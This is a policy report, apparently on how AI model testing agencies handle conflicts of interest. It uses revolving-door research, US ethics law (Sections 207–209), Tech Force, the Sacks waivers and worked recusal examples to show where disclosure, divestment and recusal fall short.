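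Lobbying makes it easier to separate the value of contacts from that of expertise. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator and followed what happened when that senator left office. The lobbyist loses a contact but knows as much about policy as before. Kempf takes their work as evidence that networks matter more than expertise in lobbying. The study shows what clients will pay for, but it is harder to learn whether those contacts change policy, because researchers often can't observe the outcome.

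### Officials who arrive from industry

Most of this research follows people who leave government, but AI agencies also need to know how former company staff behave once they join. The most detailed recent evidence comes from another part of the SEC, where staff accountants review companies' financial statements. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes 14 years of employment records that Matthew Kubic, Sara Toynbee and Rui Silva assembled for more than 250 of these reviewers. About three-quarters had links to one of the four largest accounting firms.

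Review teams at the SEC flagged errors 32 percent of the time when no member had worked for the company's auditor, and 16 to 19 percent of the time when a member had. Reviewers who had worked for the auditor also asked fewer questions and pressed companies less often to amend their statements. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the agency. Toynbee suspects they were more lenient without realising it.

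Reviewers had a 3 percent chance of being assigned a former employer's client in their first year at the SEC, and a 25 percent chance by their second. Kubic thinks the SEC was aware of the conflict. Its caution may have ended too early, since the effect lasted well beyond a year. This pattern of assignments also means they were not purely random, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the companies.

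Not every study finds this. deHaan and colleagues saw no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who hadn't, although they had usable histories for a smaller set of cases. Emery and Faccio summarise older research on American broadcasting regulators, which is also divided. One study found that commissioners from the industry favoured it, and a later one found that their background made little difference.

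### What separates the harmful cases

In each case where studies found harm, the official had room for judgement and was dealing with a past or possible future employer, though the amount of checking varied.

| Decision | Is a likely employer visible? | Who rechecks it? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting a patent | Yes, the law firm's name is on the cover sheet | A supervisor, usually as a formality | More and weaker patents for future employers |
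| Rating a company the analyst later joins | Yes | Other agencies rate the same company | Modestly inflated ratings |
| Rating securitised debt in general | Often not, since most analysts join a bank they haven't recently rated | A separate team | Banks prefer accurate analysts |
| Pursuing a civil case at the SEC | Sometimes, as the opposing law firm | Courts and the public can see the case | Tougher results on average, with some leniency |

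The most important factor seems to be whether officials can identify a prospective employer, because they can't do favours for one they can't identify. Kempf found that the same analysts, at the same agency and under the same checks, were accurate in some cases and did favours in others. The favours appeared only where an analyst could help a particular bank.

Checking decisions probably limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Patent supervisors have to approve every decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe most approvals as a "rubber stamp", partly because rejecting a junior examiner's work slows down the whole unit. Credit ratings face more scrutiny, and the favours there look smaller. This comparison is rough, because patents and credit ratings differ in many other ways and none of these studies varied the amount of checking to measure its effect.

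All of the officials in the table had discretion, so these studies can't show how people behave without it. The argument for limiting discretion therefore rests on logic. As deHaan and colleagues note, if SEC lawyers had little influence over their cases, it would hardly matter where they hoped to work next. An AI tester who runs a fixed test and must publish the score has similarly little influence over the result.

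### How far this carries over to AI

At an AI testing agency, nearly every case involves a company that is a likely future employer. A patent examiner can look for work at many law firms across the country, but a tester at the example agency who wants to work on the most advanced models has four obvious choices, and the agency tests all four. Most analysts in Kempf's study could improve their job prospects by being accurate about banks that would never hire them, an opportunity this tester would rarely have.

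The money is also different. Moving from the top of the examiner's pay range to the best starting salary for a patent attorney adds about $56,000 a year. Bloomberg Government describes OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the highest-valued start-ups in history, and their stock can form a large part of an offer. Suppose developer A offers a tester $2 million in stock over four years. That adds $500,000 a year, nearly nine times as much, before any rise in salary. (The stock award is an illustrative figure.)

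The more money a tester could earn at A, the stronger the incentive to do whatever the tester thinks A will reward. That means good testing if A hires the best testers, but silence if A avoids people who have caused it trouble. Kempf's analysts had good reason to be accurate, because their ratings were public and later revisions showed who had been right.

Much AI testing is not public. An agency may share its findings only with the developer of the model, and the American testing centre had stopped publishing its research by August 2026. Other developers then can't see how good the tester is, but the model's developer can. It may still want to hire someone who broke through its safeguards, especially if the discovery let it fix the fault quietly before release. It may be less keen on someone who used the same discovery to argue for a delay. When findings are secret, skill therefore probably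 helps a tester get hired mainly when it is useful to the company.

Hiring conditions are another reason for caution. The favours in the patent office were about twice as large in years of strong job growth as in weak years, and AI companies now compete fiercely for specialists.

The studies are least helpful on an engineer who is only on leave from A. They cover past or future jobs, but this engineer may have both at the same company, along with unvested shares (stock that A has awarded but not yet delivered). A finding that delays A's launch could immediately reduce the value of those shares. The studies do not estimate how strongly this affects someone's judgement, but the effect is probably no weaker than that of a job the engineer might never be offered.

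Researchers are unlikely to produce such an estimate for AI evaluations soon. Tabakovic and Wollmann had data on more than a million patent decisions, while the American testing centre had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. If testers who later joined the developer carried out 20 evaluations and other testers carried out another 20, favouritism as large as that found in the patent office would produce about two extra passes in the first group, which could easily happen by chance. An agency could therefore have a serious bias for years without any statistical study detecting it.

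### Counting the moves between AI companies and government

Counts of these moves exist but are incomplete. When it was published on 3 August, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials who had gone to the AI industry. By the project's September update, the total had passed 100. The project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and the data-analysis company Palantir 3.

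The Revolving Door Project is an advocacy group that wants a future Democratic administration to keep people with this background out of senior posts. Its researchers searched for former officials at AI companies and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly, including chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies and investors in AI start-ups, so many people on the list don't work for a company that an AI testing agency would test.

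Some of the jobs involve dealing with government. One former defence official now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, and a former homeland security official leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. The companies may value them for their contacts, their knowledge or both. Their job titles don't show whether they favoured either company while in office.

The list also doesn't report how many senior Biden officials left government in total, or where the rest went, so it can't be used to calculate a proportion. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a broader study by Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo examined all 6,430 directors and executive officers of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. It found that 495, or 7.7 percent, had worked in government, and only 128 of those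 had stayed in the sector they dealt with as officials. No one has published a comparable proportion for AI companies.

People have also moved from the industry into government. Common Dreams reports that a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large AI holdings, now directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. A former engineering fellow at the firm served as acting chief AI officer at the health department.

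The investor David Sacks was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He served as a special government employee, an adviser who may keep outside work but serve at most 130 days in a year. The limit counts only days worked. The Revolving Door Project stresses that he was still in the post well over 130 days after his appointment, but that alone doesn't show that he broke the limit.

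These counts measure how often people move between government and industry, not whether the moves affect agency decisions. To look for favours, a researcher would also need to know which decisions each person made about a past or future employer, and how colleagues without that connection decided similar cases. The patent office keeps a public record of each decision and the examiner who made it. If an AI agency wants others to be able to check its work later, it would have to start keeping a similar record now, even if parts of it stay confidential.

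## Deciding who may join: disclosure, divestment and waivers

A conflict of interest is easiest to deal with before the person starts work, because the candidate has seen no confidential data and can still decline if the terms are too strict. An agency lists the candidate's interests and compares them with the duties of the job. It can then refuse the appointment, require the candidate to give up the interest (divestment), keep the candidate out of matters that involve it (recusal), or give written permission to act despite it (a waiver).

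### Listing interests and matching them to duties

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code largely determines what goes on the list. It bars executive-branch employees, under criminal penalty, from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. Those interests include the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer, or a company the employee is negotiating with for a job. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the decision was unfair.

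The word "employer" matters for secondees because an engineer on leave from developer A still works for A, and A's financial interests therefore count as the engineer's. Selling every share in A would not remove the conflict. The engineer would have to resign from A or stay out of decisions that affect it.

Unvested shares also count as a financial interest. In April 2026 the White House counsel gave a limited waiver to Jetson Leder-Luis, a senior official on an anti-fraud task force, because his wife held unvested Amazon shares worth a projected $237,558. Raw Story's *White House quietly hands Trump's anti-fraud chief a curious exemption* quotes the counsel as calling the shares a "disqualifying financial interest".

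A particular matter can be a decision about named parties, such as a test of A's model. It can also be a rule aimed at a single industry, which lawyers call a matter of general applicability. A debate about whether the country should spend more on science is too broad to count.

An agency should ask about more than the statute covers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House adviser, brought in staff under a little-known hiring law. He and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. An ethics official who asked only about shares would not learn of these ties. The ties don't show that anyone stood to gain financially, and the staff may already have held those views.

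The ethics official needs as much detail about a person's duties as about their interests. At the example agency, a tester who owns shares in A has an obvious conflict when testing A's model. The tester may also have a conflict when testing B's model, because a finding that delays B's launch could help A. If the job description reads "supports model evaluation", the ethics official can't tell which of these tests the person will work on.

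### Small holdings and private shares

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes ethics regulations for the executive branch, exempts small holdings. An official may work on a matter involving specific parties while owning up to $15,000 of stock in those parties, counting the shares of a spouse and minor children. For rules that affect a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all the affected companies together. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt at any size.

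A tester with $14,000 of Microsoft shares could therefore help test a Microsoft model. If the shares rose by 10 percent, they would be worth $15,400 and the tester would have to stop, so someone has to keep checking their value after the appointment.

The exemptions for company shares apply only to publicly traded ones, such as those of Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Shares in a privately held developer don't qualify, even if they are worth only $100. At the end of June 2026, Fortune (2026) was still discussing a stock listing by Anthropic as a future event.

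An ethics official should check whether a developer's stock is publicly traded when the person applies and again on the day they start. A listing may not change much for former staff, since many of them probably hold far more than the $15,000 in publicly traded stock that the rules exempt.

### Choosing an outcome

Divestment removes the financial interest, but it isn't always possible. Selling private shares requires a buyer and often the company's consent. Holders can't sell unvested shares, only give them up. Tax can also make a forced sale expensive. OGE can issue a certificate that lets a regular employee postpone capital gains tax on such a sale, but special government employees can't get one.

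To grant a waiver, the appointing official must decide in writing, in advance and after full disclosure, that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the person's work. The law sets no dollar threshold.

The candidates below are invented, and they show how the same interest can lead to different outcomes at the example agency.

| Candidate | Interest | Duties | Reasonable outcome |
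|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | $9,000 of listed shares in B | Running fixed tests | Appoint, and keep checking the value |
| Former employee of C | $300,000 of vested private shares in C | Choosing which risks to test | Require a sale before the start date, or refuse if there is no buyer |
| Spouse of an employee of D | The spouse's job and unvested shares | Writing reports on all four developers | Offer other duties |
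| Engineer on leave from A | A job at A and unvested shares | Designing tests | Refuse |
| The same engineer | The same | Keeping the computers running | Appoint, with recusal from decisions about developers |

None of these candidates is a good case for a waiver. A waiver suits someone whose interest is minor and whose knowledge the agency can't find elsewhere. The engineer has rare knowledge but a large interest. Recusal suits the engineer only in a job that rarely involves developers, and the agency still has to check that it works in practice.

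### The US Tech Force and the ban on outside pay

The US Tech Force raises these questions for many people at once. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the program in December 2025 and plans to hire 1,000 engineers and specialists. After two years, they can apply for jobs at partner companies, which have promised to consider them (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). Employees on leave from these companies serve for one or two years on a federal salary.

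Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* lists Anduril, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among more than twenty companies from which the government planned to take managers. OPM wanted the managers to keep the company shares that would vest while they worked in government. That raised a problem under Section 209, which bars outside pay for government work. The law applies to both the company that pays and the employee who accepts, and violations can carry a prison sentence.

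OPM asked the Justice Department for advice in January 2026 and received an oral answer in February and a written opinion on 3 March. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concludes that letting such shares vest does not, on its face, break the law. A payment breaks the law only if it has an "intentional, direct link" to the government work, which the department assesses using six factors.

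The opinion applies these factors to an imaginary large, listed company with many kinds of customer. The company awarded the shares in December 2024, before any discussion of government service. The shares vest every quarter for three years as long as the person remains an employee, even while on leave. The last column applies the same factors to the engineer from developer A.

| Factor | The company in the opinion | Developer A and the example agency |
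|---|---|---|
| Dealings between the agency and the company | Probably minor for both | Close, since A is one of four companies the agency tests |
| Employee's ability to influence the agency for the company | Unlikely, with no policymaking role and with recusal | High if the engineer designs tests |
| Company's stated intent | It will confirm that it isn't paying for government work | A could easily confirm the same |
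| Signs of another motive | Rewarding past work and keeping staff | Probably the same |
| Whether others get the payment too | Yes, people on other kinds of leave | Depends on A's leave policy and how A has used it |
| Whether the payment depends on government service | No, the company had already fixed the schedule | The same, if A awarded the shares early enough |

Any company can satisfy the last four factors fairly easily. An AI testing body differs from the agency in the opinion on the first two. The Justice Department warned that a contract could be a problem if it made up a substantial part of a small agency's spending or much of the company's revenue. A testing body's findings can matter to a developer even when neither pays the other, so an ethics official there can't just copy the department's conclusion.

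The opinion also contains several practical conditions:

- A company should nominate an employee only after it has made any discretionary stock awards. A generous award just before or after a nomination would look like payment for government service.
- New shares awarded during the government job could break the law, even though old ones may continue to vest.
- Employees on government leave should get the same benefits as those who take leave for comparable reasons. The imaginary company offered up to 13 months of health insurance to people on civic leave, and the department said this might be a problem if others on leave for work elsewhere didn't get it.
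- A company with unusually strong ties to an agency might choose not to send people there, although the department doesn't think the law requires this.

### What the opinion leaves out

OPM told the Justice Department to assume that Tech Force participants would be recused from every matter affecting their own company. The opinion therefore relies on someone else to resolve the conflict under Section 208, and doesn't show that participants have resolved it.

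It also leaves out executives with complicated pay packages and employees of start-ups. The department had been told that participants would be young and relatively inexperienced, receive standard company pay, hold GS-14 positions in government and work on separate technology projects. However, an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the decision would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers joining from partner companies, rather than to the early-career recruits.

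Some managers may still have standard share awards and fit the opinion well, but an agency would have to check each one. The opinion fits OpenAI even less well, because the hypothetical company was publicly listed and OpenAI was still private when the department gave its advice.

### The arguments over Tech Force

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, thinks the old reading of Section 209 kept skilled people out of government for no good reason. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), he writes that fewer than 2 percent of American workers are in the federal workforce, and that nearly anyone the government would want from the private sector has substantial deferred pay. He argues that asking them to forfeit it would be unworkable, and that it makes little sense to treat shares they earned in earlier years as pay for a government job.

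This is a good answer to whether a company is paying its employee to work for the government, but it doesn't address the worry that an official might favour the company because they are about to receive its shares. When the official earned the shares doesn't affect how much a later decision could change their price.

OPM wants some of the recruits to help the government adopt AI. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration, and that he wouldn't have wanted an ethics lawyer to "babysit" such an adviser. He also said that without knowing what the recruits would do, it was hard to judge whether recusal would be easy.

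Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), also questions the need for the scheme. The administration had pushed out more than 20,000 technologists the year before, and she asked why it was replacing them with people who might still be beholden to another employer. She said anyone better suited to the work could leave their company first.

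Brown's solution is safer, but it would probably reduce the number of applicants, because resigning usually means losing unvested shares. Kupor accepts some risk in order to have more applicants to choose from. He told Rogelberg that he wouldn't dismiss the risk of conflicts, and that OPM would not put a former private-sector employee in a position to make a purchasing decision. That limit would do little to prevent conflicts at an agency that tests models rather than buying them.

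In August 2026, CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* asked OPM's inspector general to investigate Kupor's own stake in Robinhood, a financial company and Tech Force partner. In June, he had reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of Robinhood stock.

The complaint is only an allegation, and to show a breach of Section 208, investigators would have to establish what part he played in choosing or promoting Robinhood while he held the stock, and whether that would have had a direct and predictable effect on the company. Joining a recruitment scheme may not have changed Robinhood's value. Even so, the head of a scheme that depends on recusal should be able to show that he followed the same rules.

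### What the shares are worth during a secondment

Suppose developer A has awarded its engineer $600,000 of shares, which vest over three years in quarterly instalments of $50,000. If the engineer spends the first of those years at the example agency, $200,000 of the shares will vest during that time.

A GS-14 employee in Washington earned between about $142,000 and $185,000 in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the engineer would receive more from A that year than from the government. The $200,000 may be legal under Section 209, because A promised it for earlier work, but it still gives the engineer a large interest in A's success.

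The engineer's financial interest is also larger than $200,000, because a change in A's share price affects the whole award. If the price rises or falls by 5 percent at the start of the year, the engineer gains or loses $30,000, or about two to two and a half months of government salary. After a year, $400,000 remains unvested, and a 5 percent move would change its value by $20,000.

The small-holding exemption wouldn't apply even if A were a listed company, because the award is forty times the $15,000 limit and even a single instalment is more than three times the limit. A waiver would also be hard to justify, since the shares are worth more than three years' salary.

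The engineer could resign and forfeit the award, but $600,000 is a lot to give up for someone who may want to serve for only a year. A could instead deliver the shares early so that the engineer could sell them. The Justice Department once approved early delivery for a federal employee because the company had done the same for other former employees with legal or accounting needs. But if a former employer pays a new official more than $10,000 outside its normal practice, OGE's rules generally require the official to stay out of cases involving that employer for two years.

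The agency's easiest option is to give the engineer a job that doesn't affect A. If it needs the engineer to design tests, it should ask the engineer to resign from A and sell any stake in the company, and accept that the engineer may refuse.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks kept a much larger set of investments while advising the White House on AI and cryptocurrency. He received two waivers in March 2025, according to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation. The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed the cryptocurrency waiver on 5 March. Axios (2025) reported that the White House published the AI waiver online on 13 June.

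Warrington used the ordinary test in Section 208. In the cryptocurrency waiver, he acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but reasoned that they were too small a part of Sacks's total assets to affect his integrity. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025) by its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, cites the waiver page by page.

Sacks and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, had already sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to him. Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that they owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana before he joined the government. He kept stakes in private cryptocurrency companies through Craft. These stakes were hard to sell and made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. When Warrington signed the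 waiver, Sacks was still selling three other holdings.

David Sacks also gave up stakes in large AI companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The New York Times investigation counted at least 449 among 708 technology investments.

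The public can't tell how much money the 3.8 percent figure represents because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential. Warren had to ask for the total. Michigan Public calls him a billionaire. For every $1 billion of investments, 3.8 percent is $38 million, and a policy that raised the value of those stakes by a tenth would add $3.8 million.

Using a percentage makes some sense, because a given loss probably matters less to a rich person. But the richer the official is, the more money the test allows. OGE's exemptions use fixed dollar amounts. A good waiver would give both the percentage and the dollar amount.

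Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers". She thought they lacked rigorous analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon given in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at a substantial cost to himself. He added that OGE had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

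The cryptocurrency waiver supports only part of what he says about OGE. According to Warren's letter, Warrington recorded that he had consulted OGE but stressed that the decision belonged to the White House. He didn't record whether OGE agreed. The Lever reported that President Trump had fired OGE's director about a month earlier.

Clark also called the scope of the waivers highly unusual. The cryptocurrency waiver was limited, though. The Lever quotes Warrington as waiving conflicts only in "particular matters of general applicability". Sacks could help shape policy for the industry, but the waiver didn't permit him to decide a case about one of his companies.

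Earlier administrations used similar limits. The White House (2023) lists a 2021 waiver for Andrew Slavitt, a temporary adviser on COVID-19 with interests in three investment companies. The waiver let him work on the pandemic response even if his work affected those companies, but barred him from matters in which they were a party or represented a party.

This limit protects the public less well when an official has small stakes in hundreds of technology companies. Such a person has little reason to favour one company in a single case, but may gain from a policy that helps them all. Sacks's waiver covered most of his job, rather than one emergency as Slavitt's did. In December 2025, Sacks helped to shape an executive order against state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order. Sacks may well have believed it was good policy, but a waiver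 should have explained why his holdings were acceptable in a decision of that size.

### How long a temporary adviser can stay

Sacks could keep working for Craft because he was a special government employee. Section 209's ban on outside pay doesn't apply to these advisers. The law is more lenient with them partly because they are limited to 130 days of service, so counting those days accurately is part of the safeguard.

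In September 2025, eight Democratic and independent members of Congress asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked, noting that it was the administration's 167th business day (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Under OGE's guidance, any day with more than trivial work counts, so a day of meetings or emails in California could count.

Someone working slightly less than four days a week would still have been under 130 days by then, and Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under that limit. But nobody outside the White House could check. An agency that takes on a temporary adviser should record each day the adviser works and publish the total.

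Sacks resigned from the post in March 2026, but still co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. Anyone who takes a new government role needs to have their interests checked against the new duties, because an old waiver covers only the duties it was written for.

### Collin Burns's lost appointment

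In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, the American AI testing centre. He reportedly gave up his Anthropic stock, but lost the job within days.

Accounts differ on how far the appointment had gone. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. In other coverage, Burns already had the job when the administration removed him.

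The department didn't mention a conflict of interest in its explanation. The administration was on very bad terms with Anthropic, and Fortune was reporting by June that administration officials had attacked no other technology company in the same way. Politics is therefore a plausible reason, but these accounts don't establish it.

A careful ethics official might still have had doubts about Burns. Selling shares doesn't remove loyalty to former colleagues, and OGE's rules generally require officials to stay out of cases involving a recent employer for a year unless the agency authorises them to take part. That would seriously limit the director of an office that tests Anthropic's models. The department could have refused him on those grounds, or let a deputy handle Anthropic for the first year.

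Sacks's waivers at least give critics some reasoning to challenge. An agency should also write down why it turns someone away, and remove private details if it publishes the reasons. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to people from different companies.

### Cooling-off periods

Screening also has to cover what happens when a person leaves. A cooling-off period bars certain work or contacts for a time after a job ends. In the United States, Section 207 permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on, and it bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. The law restricts contact with the government, so a tester could join developer A immediately after leaving and help it prepare for the agency's tests without contacting the agency.

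Whether the one-year ban applies depends mostly on pay. In 2025 it covered officials with a basic salary of about $195,000 or more. A GS-14 employee in Washington earned at most about $185,000, so the ban would not apply to a Tech Force engineer at that grade.

In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied federal payroll records and found an unusual number of salaries just below the threshold that triggers the ban. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent dealings with high-paying industries. They estimated that about a third of regulators in those agencies kept their pay below the threshold to avoid the ban, giving up around 5 percent of what they could have earned.

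Their results suggest that even a one-year ban on lobbying hurts officials' job prospects, since officials wouldn't otherwise give up pay to avoid it. The results also show that officials can easily get around a pay threshold. An AI agency could instead base its restrictions on duties, and apply them to anyone who designs tests or sees confidential results.

A long ban could put off good recruits. A ban on working for A would also make a secondment from A pointless, because the engineer is supposed to return. The agency could instead agree with A that, for a year after returning, the engineer won't deal with the agency or prepare A's models for the agency's tests. CREW complained that it was unclear what rules Tech Force had for people going back to their companies.

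British practice has the same weak point. Under the Business Appointment Rules, senior civil servants need approval for outside jobs for two years after they leave, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The rules have extended to people seconded into the civil service, except those who return to their original employer and stay there for two years. The exception makes secondments practical, but it covers the employer with the most to gain.

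British rules on entering government rely more on managers' judgement than American ones do. Under the Civil Service Management Code, civil servants must declare any shares and business interests, including those of close family, that they could further through their official position. The department can then tell them to keep or sell the interest, or how to manage it. There is no general exemption like the American $15,000 one, so a department can act on a small holding if the job is sensitive, or allow a large one. A secondee's main contract is still with the company, so the department should put these duties into the secondment agreement.

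### Why disclosure is not enough

An agency short of staff may be tempted to appoint someone with a conflict of interest and simply disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed its value with the help of a suggestion from an adviser who had a closer look.

Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the experimenters disclosed it. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They did worse than guessers who didn't know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

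The researchers suggested two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount what they say, and a warning may make them feel freer to give biased advice. At the example agency, the engineer could remind colleagues of the job at A and then argue more forcefully that a risk is far-fetched. The colleagues would know about the conflict, but they wouldn't know how much of the argument to ignore.

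The experiment used a simple game with small payments, and its advisers couldn't get rid of their conflict. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) tested what happens when advisers can. When they had to disclose a conflict, many avoided having one so that they would have nothing to report. Disclosure therefore seems more useful before an appointment, while a candidate can still sell the shares or turn down the job, than as a warning to colleagues afterwards.

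A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the European Union's AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to choose experts who are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must also publish a declaration of interests.

An engineer on leave from A would struggle to meet that requirement, no matter how good the recusal plan. The EU gives up some recent industry experience in return for a panel whose members don't work for the companies they discuss. Professors who used to work for a developer, or whose laboratories receive its money, are harder cases. The Act doesn't specify how many years or how much funding would make someone dependent, so the Commission has to judge each case. Outsiders can use the published declarations to question its choices.

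## Writing a recusal and checking that it can work

An engineer on leave from developer A could reasonably keep the example agency's computers running on the condition, called a recusal, that they stay out of decisions about developers. The duty to step aside can exist without a written document, but the colleagues who assign work need to know exactly which work not to give the engineer.

### What to put in writing

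The invented agency might write this:

> From 4 January 2027, the engineer will take no part in any matter involving developer A, or any other company where the engineer has a job, owns shares or is discussing future work. These matters include tests of A's models, comparisons between A's models and others, the order in which the agency runs its tests, and any test method or standard that will apply to A. Taking part includes giving informal advice and commenting on a colleague's draft. The head of operations will check each new task before the engineer sees any papers, give excluded tasks to the deputy head of computing, and record the date, the subject and who took over. The recusal ends on 31 December 2027, when the engineer leaves the agency. If the engineer stays longer, it continues until a year after the engineer's last financial tie to A ends.

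The words about future work matter if the engineer resigns from A with a promise of getting the job back. An ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics treats such an arrangement like a current job.

The head of operations acts as the screener, the person who routes work away from the engineer. Without a screener, the engineer would find out that a file concerned A only by reading it. The deputy who takes over shouldn't report to the engineer, or the engineer could still influence the decision.

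### Which decisions the rule covers

Section 208 covers decisions about named parties and rules aimed at one industry, but not broad policy. An industry rule is covered only if it focuses on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

| Kind of decision | Example | Does the engineer from A have to stay out? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter involving specific parties | Whether A's model passed a cyberattack test | Yes |
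| Particular matter of general applicability | A test method for all developers of very large models | Yes, if it would directly and predictably affect A |
| Broad policy | How the government should train more programmers | No |

Some decisions are hard to classify. A plan for the whole government to use more AI affects every department and most of the public, so it looks like broad policy, but a handful of developers would receive much of the money. An agency can address this by writing a recusal that is broader than the law requires and names the policy subjects it covers.

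It should also classify the work before the official starts, because a later classification can be hard to trust even if it is sound. In February 2019, ethics lawyers at the US Interior Department issued a memorandum on how to classify decisions about two large Californian water projects. The Campaign Legal Center (2019), a watchdog group, objected that the memorandum's conclusions didn't fit established interpretations. The group also suspected that the department had written it after the fact to protect its acting secretary, David Bernhardt, from allegations that he had worked on matters he used to lobby on.

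### Counting the work that remains

Suppose the example agency wants the engineer to review test results instead of running computers. Each year it handles 100 matters, with 20 about each of the four developers alone and 20 about all four. The engineer must stay out of the 20 about A and the 20 about all four, but can work on the other 60.

This assumes that results about B, C and D don't affect the value of A. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) shows when such an effect requires recusal. An official on a panel choosing a computer supplier has a financial interest in a company called DEF. If DEF bids, the official must leave the panel, because a win for any bidder affects DEF. If DEF doesn't bid, the official can stay, even if one of the bidders competes with DEF for private customers. The effect on DEF would then be "at most indirect and speculative". The copy of the rules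 on CustomsMobile still included this example in 2025.

By that reasoning, the engineer could probably review a test of only B's model, but not a ranking of all four developers. A ranking is like a contract that A has bid for, because a lower score for B directly helps A.

The legal threshold for recusal may be too lenient in a market with four suppliers. If a bad result delays B's launch by six months, many of B's customers will have only three other suppliers to choose from, including A. If results about rivals affect A's value, the engineer has to recuse from all 100 matters.

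American drug regulation offers a precedent for the stricter view. Experts who advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may need a waiver if they have an interest in a competing product, and older FDA guidance provides for disclosing whether the waived interest is in the product's sponsor or a competitor. Public Citizen, a consumer group, describes a panel member who received a waiver in January 2002 because she owned stock in two companies with competing products. One holding was worth between $5,001 and $25,000.

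The 40 matters can also take up much more than 40 percent of the engineer's time. If a matter about one developer takes two days and a matter about all four takes ten, the year's work comes to 360 days, and the engineer would have to give up 240 of them, or two-thirds.

The calculation works for other agencies too. If results about rivals don't count, the share of matters that an official must leave is:

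share to leave = share that concerns every company + (share that concerns one company ÷ number of companies)

For the example agency, that share is 20 percent plus a quarter of 80 percent, or 40 percent. An agency with the same mix of work that oversees 20 companies would lose the official on only 24 percent of matters. If half of the example agency's matters concerned every developer, the share would rise to 62.5 percent. Recusal therefore works best when an agency oversees many companies and deals with them one at a time, but AI testing bodies oversee few developers and often need to compare them.

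### Jobs that recusal doesn't suit

Recusal suits a narrow role in which few tasks involve the official's company and someone else can easily take them over. It fails for comparative testing because every result affects every developer in the comparison. It also fails for standard-setting because an industry-wide standard applies to the official's company too.

A leader's recusal has two further weaknesses. The substitute is usually a deputy who depends on the leader for promotion and a budget, and who may guess what the leader would like. Leaders also make broad choices that the recusal doesn't cover. For example, a director who moves money from cyberattack tests to biology tests could spare A an awkward finding without deciding any matter about A.

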